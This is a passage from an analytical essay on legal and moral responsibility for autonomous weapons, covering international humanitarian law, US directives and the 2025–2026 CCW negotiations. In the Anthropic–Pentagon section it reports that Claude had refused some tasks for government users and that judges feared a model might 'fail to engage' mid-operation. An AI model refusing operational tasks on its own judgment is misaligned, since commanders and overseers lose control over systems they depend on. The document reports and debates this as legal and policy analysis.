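Some critics would object to an autonomous weapon's strike even if the commander had understood everything and accepted all the blame. They think it is wrong in itself to let a machine control whether a person lives or dies, however good the machine is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list this among the main objections to autonomous weapons and name the Holy See among those who raise it. The introduction to *EIA Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from Ethics & International Affairs, distinguishes drones, which distant humans operate, from autonomous weapons, where "the robot itself determines who should live or die".

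The objection can be reworded so that it holds even if the robot determines nothing and people decided to use it. When software kills by profile, no person ever considers the victim as a human being and judges that there is sufficient reason to kill him. He dies because he, or the vehicle he was in, matched a description. Shifting responsibility between an engineer and a general does not answer this objection, because it applies whichever of them wrote the description.

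The usual reply is that war has never treated people much better. An artilleryman shelling a trench does not consider each soldier in it, and a bomber crew may never see anyone. If dignity requires individual attention, much of ordinary warfare violates it. Defenders of the objection can accept that conclusion, or say that the artilleryman at least judges that there are enemies in the trench now, while a commander who launches a searching drone makes no judgement about any actual group of people. This is a real difference, but it is hard to say whether it concerns dignity or only knowledge. A remote operator looking at a small bright shape on a thermal camera may also give little thought to the human being there.

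If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than the alternatives, the people it spared would have reason to prefer it, even if the alternatives would have killed them with more respect. Anyone who thinks that killing by profile is always wrong must be willing to accept those extra deaths. Treating dignity as one consideration among several avoids that commitment, and someone who holds this view could still reasonably object far more strongly to using a profile to target people than to using one to target missiles, which carry no people.

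## Duties under existing law and national policy

Lawyers can say what people must do before an attack without first settling who controls the weapon. The main text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Britain, China and Russia are parties to it, while the United States and Israel accept many of its targeting rules as binding customary law without being parties. Customary law comes from what states consistently do and regard as obligatory. The protocol's drafters wrote duties for people and governments and did not have in mind drones that search for targets, so lawyers have to work out which duties fall on the operator, the commander and the designer.

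### The operator

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places most of its precautions in attack on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and an operator who enters limits that someone else chose may have done neither. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack is wider, because the article does not specify who must act. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that this duty covers only people with the authority and the practical possibility to stop the attack.

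The remote crew in the hypothetical attack could hold fire until 14:27, and did so while the farm lorry was close. The operator of the searching drone could no longer stop an attack after he lost the radio link at 14:05, so on the British reading he no longer had a duty to do so. If the army had kept the link and given him a stop button, he would still have had that duty, but only for what he could make out on the screen in the time available.

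An operator who activates the drone under orders could still commit a crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, excuses a subordinate who carries out an unlawful order only if he was legally obliged to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. An order to release the drone over a crowded market would be manifestly unlawful. An order covering a stretch of valley road would look ordinary to an operator who had never seen the drone's test results.

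### The commander

The commander authorises the attack, so Article 57 clearly applies to him. He must verify the target and spare civilians as far as is feasible. States commonly take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. If he had a remotely piloted drone that could have reached the road, choosing the searching drone would be hard to defend, because the remote crew could have verified the carrier. If jamming would have brought the remote drone down, he would have a better case, but he would still have had to consider not attacking.

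A commander who neglects precautions puts his state in breach of the law, but he does not necessarily commit a crime. The Rome Statute punishes intentionally directing an attack against civilians, and launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. The Court's judges have held that knowing a result will follow means being virtually certain of it. In the earlier calculation, about 12% of the drone's selections were wrong in the first area at the high threshold. If every wrong object was a civilian vehicle, a commander who sends one drone takes about a 12% risk of hitting civilians, which is far from virtual certainty. If he sends a hundred over similar ground, and their errors are independent, the chance that none of them hits civilians is about three in a million. He would then be virtually certain that civilians would die, though he would not know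 which ones. It is unsettled whether that amounts to intentionally attacking civilians, since he wanted every drone to hit a carrier.

Other courts have required less. In 2003 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces besieged Sarajevo, and held that recklessness was enough for the crime of wilfully attacking civilians. Under that standard, a commander who knew of a high risk and accepted it could be guilty after a single strike. It therefore matters a good deal which court tries the case. Of the five countries named above, only Britain has joined the International Criminal Court.

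Command responsibility concerns crimes by subordinates. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if he knew or should have known that forces under his effective control were committing crimes, or were about to, and he failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. A drone has no intentions, so it cannot commit the underlying crime. The doctrine would cover a commander who ignored an operator's habit of deliberately extending the search area over a village, but not one who sent out an unreliable drone with an honest operator. To convict the second commander, a prosecutor would have to treat the drone as the commander's own weapon and prove the commander's own intent or recklessness, and could not rely on the easier "should have known" standard.

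### When the attack begins

The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". In the software attack, the violence might begin when the operator activates the drone at 14:05 or when the drone engages an object at 14:27. Which moment counts as the start affects nearly every duty in Article 57.

If the attack begins at activation, people are present to perform the duties. They must verify and weigh whatever they can beforehand, and their duty to cancel the attack starts at activation, which is a reason to keep a communications link to the weapon. Nobody could honestly make these judgements for a weapon that will search for six months, so this reading indirectly limits how long a weapon can operate. If the attack begins only at engagement, an army might argue that the software's own check at 14:27 counts as verification. Critics would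 answer that the duty belongs to people, and that nobody was carrying it out at that time.

The activation reading is also dangerous if an army treats a whole deployment as one attack. Suppose ten strikes each destroy a carrier, and only the tenth harms civilians, killing twenty passengers on a nearby bus. If the strikes count as one attack, the commander may weigh the twenty deaths against all ten carriers. Under the ICRC's reading, he must weigh them against the one carrier destroyed in that strike, because each strike is a separate attack, even though it still begins at activation.

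The same question arose with mines. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol records a general feeling that a laid mine amounts to an attack once it directly endangers someone. Applied to the drone, this view would put the start of the attack at about 14:20, when the drone arrived at the rectangle and someone came within its reach. The operator could no longer intervene by then, so with this third starting time people would still have to perform their duties before launch.

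### The designer

Article 57 does not mention designers. Their work comes under Article 36 of the Protocol, which requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty falls on the government, even when it buys the weapon abroad, and not on the engineer or manufacturer. The Protocol sets up no body to check the reviews and does not require governments to publish them.

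A reviewer can approve a rifle for use almost anywhere, because a soldier will aim it. The error rate of a drone that searches for targets depends on how common those targets are in the area, so a reviewer can sensibly approve it only for specified conditions, and the approval helps only if the commander knows what they are. Additional Protocol I also does not specify how large a software change, such as retraining the classifier, must be to make a weapon new.

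Time pressure on reviewers is also growing. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed on 28 September 2026 to speed up the fielding of anti-drone weapons. Under the memorandum, lawyers should finish their review within ten days of receiving the information they need. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth reissued the memorandum in November. Ten days may be plenty for reviewing a net gun or a jammer, but it is very little for a neural network if the test data do not match the place where soldiers will use it.

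There are two views on whether an engineer could be criminally liable for a classifier finished six years before the war in which it kills civilians. One is that the engineer could not be liable, because a war crime requires an armed conflict and there was none when the engineer did the work. The other is that the crime is the wartime strike, and people can assist a crime before it happens. The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges accepted that aiding may come before, during or after the crime. I have found no tribunal that has applied this principle to weapons software.

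Even if the timing is no obstacle, the engineer can be an accomplice only if someone else committed a crime, and there may be no crime if the commander believed the manual and intended no harm to civilians. Liability also depends on the engineer's state of mind. The Rome Statute requires an accomplice to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, while the Yugoslavia tribunal generally required knowledge that the act would assist it. An engineer who knows only that armies sometimes misuse weapons meets neither standard.

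Civilians far from the battlefield can be convicted for supplying the means to commit war crimes. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg sentenced Bruno Tesch and his deputy to death for supplying poison gas that they knew the SS was using to kill prisoners, but acquitted their technician. Dutch courts later convicted Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq chemicals for mustard gas in the 1980s. In both cases, the crimes were already under way when the men made their sales.

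The case against a designer is much stronger if he secretly trains the software to identify ambulances as targets. The commander who launches it is then his unwitting instrument, and the Rome Statute covers crimes committed through another person even if that person is innocent. An engineer who was merely careless is unlikely to be convicted of a war crime. Civil claims are also difficult. In the United States, a contractor that followed precise, government-approved specifications can often escape liability for a design defect, provided it warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. This condition gives manufacturers a reason to make their warnings clear.

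### The state

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and the Protocol requires it to pay compensation where the case demands. A claimant does not have to identify a guilty individual, so the philosophers' responsibility gap does not arise in the same form. The claimant must still prove a breach, and a mistaken strike after careful precautions may not be a breach. Foreign states usually have immunity in national courts, and the International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have consented. Even a successful claim would not meet Sparrow's demand that a person answer for the deaths.

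### The Pentagon's directive

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 sets out American policy on autonomous weapons and binds the department's own staff and forces. Read strictly, its requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies to the weapon's design, which must allow people to exercise that judgment. A separate provision requires those who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

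The American delegation said in its 2018 Geneva paper that the appropriate level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. This flexibility suits an armed force that has to defend ships from missiles and also fight near villages, but it makes it hard for outsiders to show that any particular level was too low. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for not clearing up ambiguities in the old one.

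Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends partly on tactics. A homing missile that finds its target after launch can qualify if the crew's procedures maximize the chance that only the selected targets are within the seeker's view. However, a weapon with both a semi-autonomous and an autonomous mode generally needs the review for autonomous weapons. An American force that bought such a drone could not avoid the review just by promising to use the semi-autonomous mode.

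Senior officials review an autonomous weapon twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve it before formal development. The same officials must approve it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. The officials verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets, that tests cover realistic conditions and enemy countermeasures, and that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it does not behave as intended. Lawyers conduct a preliminary review before development and a full one before fielding.

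Four categories are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect crewed bases, ships or vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, if they engage only objects;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

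The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive excludes cyber tools, so a modern Stuxnet would need no approval under it. The drone in the invented attack and a weapon that selects people as targets would each need both approvals, but the directive does not ban either of them.

The directive requires a new review when a weapon's algorithms, targets or intended environment change substantially, and it requires commanders to use the weapon consistently with its testing and approval. A commander who sent a drone approved for empty desert to farmland at harvest time could therefore violate the directive even if the software worked as designed.

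The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already contained the exemption for cyber tools and the phrase about appropriate judgment. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, describes the 2023 revision as the first major update. The revision added the exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles. It still covers only the Defense Department, and *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out that this excludes the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

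Outsiders cannot easily tell how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly refused to discuss specific weapons with reporters. Congress has since required annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notice of any waiver.

### The 2026 order to update it

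In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the defence secretary to issue an updated directive within ninety days, by 3 September, and review it every year. No new version appears to have become public by mid-November, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. The secretary must notify Congress of changes within thirty days, but that notice need not be public.

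The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it as needed. Taken literally, that would rule out an AI drone that flies without a communications link, though the Pentagon may read it more loosely. The memorandum also makes commanders accountable, but that passage concerns censorship, surveillance and civil liberties and does not assign blame for a mistaken strike.

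American targeting doctrine had already changed in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on the unpublished doctrine. The doctrine describes a future in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it, and in which wars "may require" completely autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing present practice, which neither the doctrine nor the 2023 directive makes a lasting rule.

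### Other governments and the ICRC

Britain's defence ministry said in its 2022 policy on military AI that weapons which identify, select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement". It accepts that people may provide this by setting a system's operating limits in advance, without supervising it in real time. The government also says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. But since setting limits on area and time might count as human involvement, this position might still allow weapons that select and attack targets unsupervised within those limits.

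China told the Geneva talks in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Its definition was extremely narrow, and few armies would want a weapon that met it. The weapon had to be lethal, operate without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop, have indiscriminate effects, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The hypothetical drone meets the first three conditions but does not learn in flight, so China's ban would not cover it.

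Russia argues that existing law is sufficient. It accepts that people must keep control of weapons but wants each state to choose how, for example by limiting targets, time and area. Israel also opposes a new treaty. It says that people apply judgement throughout a weapon's life, from development to use, and that autonomy may help armies comply with the law. These are positions that governments are prepared to defend in public, and they provide little evidence of how their forces behave.

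The ICRC's recommended rules are much stricter. Besides banning unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people, the ICRC wants states to limit how long, how widely and how often other autonomous weapons can strike. Forces should use them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and a person should be able to supervise them and intervene in time. The hypothetical drone would meet the rule on targets, because a carrier is military by nature, and it had a short deadline and a limit of one attack. It would fail the rule on civilians because of the village, and the rule on supervision because it had no radio link. A commander could probably defend using it under the American, British, Chinese and Russian policies, and the ICRC's rules don't yet bind him because they are only proposals.

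### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to set its own limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude by contract. According to the company's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and that September it insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

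Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current frontier models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he accepted that the military must make operational decisions and said that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. The Pentagon objected that commanders could not rely on a model whose maker might restrict it. On 4 March 2026, Hegseth notified the company that he had designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. This was shortly before the talks gave way to litigation and around the start of a war with Iran in which American forces reportedly used Claude.

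The courts have split over the government's actions against Anthropic. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one supply chain risk designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk narrowly, as the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system.

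On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system, and according to Anthropic, the majority took this to include arranging, operating or controlling it, whatever the motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as reasoning that the Pentagon could reasonably fear a critical defence system would "fail to engage", because Anthropic could enforce its contractual limits through the model's training and Claude had already refused some tasks for government users. The majority found no retaliation, because in its view the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

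Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to guard against threats such as foreign sabotage, and warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

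Neither court had to decide whether using Claude in an autonomous weapon would be lawful. The wider question is whether a supplier may set conditions on lethal use. Ordinarily, a company can decline to sell and the Pentagon can buy elsewhere. The designation goes further by keeping other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The Pentagon's best argument is about authority, since voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's usage policy. That argument is strongest when a model refuses a task in the middle of an operation. It is weaker against a written condition both sides know beforehand, because a commander can plan around it or choose another product.

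The June memorandum requires the government to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which its forces depend. It also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but allows waivers of up to a year. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets the order as covering companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products.

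Anthropic's condition is also less precise than it sounds because, as Just Security observes, people do not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The condition would cover a supervised gun that shoots down missiles under the Pentagon's definition, but not if "fully autonomous" means only that nobody can intervene.

The manufacturer's warning has legal weight whatever the courts decide about the condition based on it. Article 57 requires a commander to take feasible precautions when choosing a weapon, so he would have to consider a manufacturer's statement that its model is not reliable enough to select targets. If he used the model for that purpose anyway and it killed civilians, he could not easily claim that he had not been warned.

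## What states agreed and rejected in Geneva

The ICRC's stricter rules are only proposals, but governments have discussed since 2014 whether to turn something like them into law. The record of those talks is good evidence of what governments will publicly accept as human control, but weak evidence of how their armies fight. Governments have so far given up little by agreeing to texts in Geneva, because none of the texts is binding.

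The members of the CCW decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They first met to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014 and created the Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, which the United States helped to draft, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. Under these principles, IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people cannot hand their responsibility for obeying it to a machine. One principle is that people may interact with a weapon in various ways and at various stages of its life, which left open whether the operator, the commander or the designer had to exercise control. The Review Conference of 2021 recognised the principles but agreed on no new rules, as Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert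 mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported. In 2023 the members asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether that instrument would be a treaty.

### The draft of December 2025

From 2024 the group worked on a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can recognise, choose and apply force to a target "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks". It adds that a weapon still fits this description even if an operator has set the parameters of its targets.

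The drone in the invented attack therefore fits the draft's definition. The commander chose armoured carriers, a rectangle and a deadline, and the operator typed them in, but neither did anything while the drone searched for a carrier and struck. Under this draft, setting conditions beforehand does not count as intervening in the execution. Without the added sentence, a government could have argued that hardly any weapon is autonomous, since a person sets some parameters for all of them.

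The draft also states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to make sure that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. States should ensure such control through measures that include:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects;
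- no significant change to the mission parameters by the system without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" a mechanism by which it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself;
- a defined perimeter, with only military objects as targets.

The drone is therefore still an autonomous weapon despite the commander's limits, but those limits count towards the control that people must have over it. This means a weapon can attack without any operator's approval and still, in some contexts, be under the control that the draft calls for.

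The hypothetical drone largely meets these measures, since the commander had limited its targets, area, time and number of attacks, and it did not learn in flight. Even the missing radio link may be acceptable, because the words "and/or" allow designers to replace the operator's stop button with a timer that shuts the weapon down. Compliance is most doubtful in the village, because the commander had to anticipate the effects adequately and could hardly do so without a fair idea of how many carriers and tractors were in the rectangle. The draft does not specify how much control any particular context requires.

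*CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, reports that in 2025 the chair asked delegations whether the term "context-appropriate" acknowledges that people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target. The December measures nearly amount to a yes, because none of them requires a person to approve each attack, and the draft omits the phrase "over individual attacks", which was in Article 36's original demand.

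The December draft's rule about changes has a gap because it protects only "mission parameters", which the draft does not define. A drone could broaden its stored profile of a carrier in flight without changing the rectangle or the deadline. Later drafting seems to have closed this gap. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September 2026, describes the draft then under discussion as ensuring that only a human can change the target parameters as well as the mission parameters.

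The December draft also required states to take its prohibitions and control measures into account in the "design, development, and use" of the weapons. States had to test the weapons in realistic simulations, review any modification that significantly affected how the weapons select targets, reduce bias in data sets, and keep human judgement and control across the whole life cycle. These duties all fall on states and would affect engineers only through government contracts and reviews.

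### An exception for groups of targets

The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4–5 September 2026, after the chair proposed to "stop the clock" so that the last day of the session could formally continue. The United Nations disarmament office lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026).

The sentence on target parameters survived in substance but gained an exception. According to a software-generated United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, in den Bosch explained the paragraph a few hours before adoption. He said a weapon still counts as autonomous if people specify only a category or class of targets and the system determines which objects within it to engage. He distinguished this from a "specific group of targets", which he said means a grouping determined by the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack, such as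 a particular formation.

The Pentagon's directive likewise distinguishes a tank formation from a model of tank. The exception raises the same difficulty, because the tanks may have scattered by the time the weapons arrive. Several delegations recognized this in the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Ireland called the exception a loophole, because an operator's assessment of a target or group becomes less reliable the longer the system operates. Brazil wanted to tie the exception to the time and circumstances of the attack. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets" to "a specific group of targets", because the first wording would make clear that a person had determined every target in the group, while the second might let the system pick individual ones.

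The chair kept the phrase "specific group of targets". His explanation partly answers the objection, since people must have determined the group themselves, but it mentions no time limit. A swarm sent after a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier might therefore fall outside the description and the control measures that depend on it, though the law of armed conflict would still apply. New Zealand asked delegations to read the exception narrowly and not to treat it as removing safeguards that would otherwise be relevant.

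In den Bosch said that the description covers systems based on what they can do, and that the group had considered and rejected narrower wording based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. A drone with both a supervised and an autonomous mode is therefore covered, even if its owner promises to use only the supervised one.

Delegations also argued about the word "lethal". South Korea suggested limiting the description to weapons that engage with lethal force or cause death. Panama objected that the law also protects civilians from injury and protects their property. The chair kept the compromise, under which "lethal" stays in the name but a weapon is not excluded just because it can be used without killing anyone.

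### The other clauses compared

A week after the adoption, in den Bosch summarised the result for the committee preparing the next Review Conference, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch, which took part in the session, published a list of what the final text had lost. In August, the ICRC had commented on the July draft in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). These accounts and the chair's earlier explanations can be compared.

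| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Adopted report, as participants describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Which weapons | Those that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | Those "capable of" doing so, whatever their purpose |
| Target parameters | Setting them does not exclude a weapon | The same for a class of targets; separate treatment for a specific group that people have determined |
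| Human control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement", in Turkey's words |
| Limits on targets, time, area and number of engagements; deactivation | Recommended | Not among the losses that Human Rights Watch lists |
| Changes by the system | No significant change to mission parameters without human intervention | Turkey says that autonomous functions remain allowed within limits a person has authorised |
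| Restriction to military objects | Recommended | The July draft had already dropped a restriction on targets, according to the ICRC |
| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain" if nobody could use the weapon lawfully | Removed by the chair on 3 September |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | References removed |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Reference removed |
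| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Not mentioned | In the July draft, then removed |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular IHL | Only IHL, according to Human Rights Watch; "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the chair |

The change of wording on human control may matter. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch had urged delegations to attach the word "human" to both "judgement" and "control". If the adopted text reads as Turkey quoted it, an army could argue that limits built into software amount to "control" even if no person is exercising it at the time. Human Rights Watch still describes the report as affirming human control. In another United Nations transcript, a delegation argued that the term "human control" was necessary for deciding who would be legally responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a violation.

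In den Bosch said he removed the clause on manufacture and transfer because some delegations could not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia asked for a reference to the risk that such weapons end up in the wrong hands.

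It is less clear who asked for the other deletions. Human Rights Watch says that "certain states, including Russia and the United States" insisted on weakening widely supported provisions, but it does not match each deletion to a government. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. The public transcripts do not settle the question, because the chair had moved the discussion of the paragraphs on human control to an informal meeting on the evening of 3 September. The American suggestions that South Korea discussed openly were small wording changes, such as "a human being" for "a human".

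### What the deletions mean for designers

The December draft had no rule that weapons be predictable or explainable. The July draft added one, which the ICRC valued because it specified how the weapon itself had to function. On 3 September, some delegations were still objecting that its terms were not agreed legal language, and the chair defended the wording. Both the rule and the words "design and development", which were already in the December draft, were eventually removed.

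Predictability remains relevant through a different clause. Both the December and July drafts prohibited the use of a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires, and Turkey's statement on the last evening still refers to that paragraph. This clause governs use, so if a classifier behaves erratically in fog, the commander has to realise that he cannot anticipate what the weapon will do and decide not to use it. The deleted rule would have required the government to have engineers fix the classifier or to do without it.

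The deletions thus shift more of the burden from the designer to the commander, who depends on the designer for nearly everything he knows about the weapon's faults. In den Bosch's summary mentions a requirement that the use and anticipated effects "can be understood". That helps a commander, but it is weaker than the December wording, under which states should ensure that people understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations. In den Bosch made the change because it is difficult to ensure that someone understands. A state might meet the new wording by supplying a manual that nobody reads, but this would not meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which requires at least one person who does understand.

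The report still touches on designers' work. The chair's summary includes measures to reduce risks at various stages of a weapon's life, and Turkey's statement refers to legal reviews, which necessarily examine what engineers have built. Despite the deletions, governments may still consider design important for control. The American delegation had argued in 2018 that people can exercise judgement through automation, which makes the designer's work central. A government can believe that and still want no international rules about its laboratories. Turkey voiced this concern openly, declaring that nothing in the report should restrict legitimate research and industry or require anyone to share source code or training data.

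### What governments think they agreed to

Turkey was the clearest about how little it had conceded. It understood the references to control and human judgement as creating no standard beyond existing law, and said they should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" over a weapon "at every phase of its use". It also understood the report to permit autonomous functions, "including for self-protection and navigation", within mission parameters that a human had previously authorised. It repeated that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

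Turkey was partly rejecting a demand for constant direct control at every phase, which few supporters of human control have made. The ICRC asks only that a person be able to supervise and intervene. The clause about previously authorised parameters goes further. Turkey's examples are harmless, but the word "including" leaves room for targeting. In that case, a commander's limits would count as the human control, and no operator would have to watch. The other delegations' silence does not prove that they share this reading, but Turkey announced it a few hours before they adopted the report by consensus.

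Russia repeated to the preparatory committee that existing law is enough and that each state should choose its own form of human control. On that view, the phrase in the report commits Russia to very little, because Russia would judge whether its own control was adequate. Russia also said that autonomous weapons had considerable advantages, which could reduce harm, and it wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion.

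Austria drew the opposite conclusion from the same report and asked the Review Conference to start negotiating a protocol, a binding addition to the CCW. It found the result well below its expectations, but said that ten years of talks had produced a solid basis and that another mandate only to discuss the issue would solve nothing. Britain stressed the need to preserve consensus. China supported further development of rules and hoped for a mandate acceptable to all, which left its position on a treaty unclear.

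The United States has long preferred a non-binding text. At the 2021 Review Conference, Stern reported, its delegation said such a text would help clarify what international law requires and promote responsible behaviour. A non-binding text can do that among governments that intend to comply, but if a government does not comply, the others cannot complain of a treaty breach.

The ICRC considered the July draft strong enough to begin negotiations, but wanted to add its ban on targeting people and its restriction to objects that are military by nature. It justifies the restriction with the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The December draft's "military objects" could have covered the bus while the soldiers were aboard, but the ICRC's wording would exclude it even then.

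### The vote in New York

In October 2026 the First Committee of the United Nations General Assembly, where all member states can vote on disarmament questions, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons with 163 states in favor. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. The committee decides by majority, so one state cannot block a resolution there the way it could in Geneva.

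The General Assembly vote count overstates the support for a treaty in Geneva. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that were ready to move to negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 voting members. A year earlier, Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, had covered a joint statement by 42 states. By November, nearly 100 countries had backed binding negotiations, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Support has grown, but voting for a General Assembly resolution commits a government to less than negotiating a treaty it may have to sign. The resolution is not binding, and most of the countries in the majority do not build these weapons and cannot write rules for the countries that do.

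### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November. Campaigners had asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol within one year, as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) sets out. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

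Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled for a softer verb, which Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives as "develop" and CNA as "elaborate". The expert group now has two years to elaborate an instrument and recommend its legal nature, which could be a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that a majority wanted binding rules and that the United States and Russia opposed them.

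Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", as did the Swiss ambassador who presided. She conceded that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026, but noted that one was still possible. Their assessment has some merit. The previous mandate covered only the elements of a possible instrument, while the new one calls for the instrument itself within a fixed period. States that insisted for years on further discussion have accepted that it should produce a document.

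The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots spoke of a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called the decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The critics have the better case on the question that matters most to them, because the conference postponed the choice between a treaty and a declaration and left the consensus rule in place. The states that kept "negotiate" out of the mandate in November can keep "binding" out of the recommendation in 2028, and they can use the two years to field weapons they will then be reluctant to give up.

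Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the Geneva talks. When the talks failed in 2021, campaigners suggested that willing states agree among themselves and then put pressure on the others, as happened with anti-personnel mines. Such a treaty could require a person to approve or supervise each attack, which the consensus text does not. Russia and the United States never joined the mine ban and would be unlikely to join this treaty.

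## Experiments on operators and surveys about responsibility

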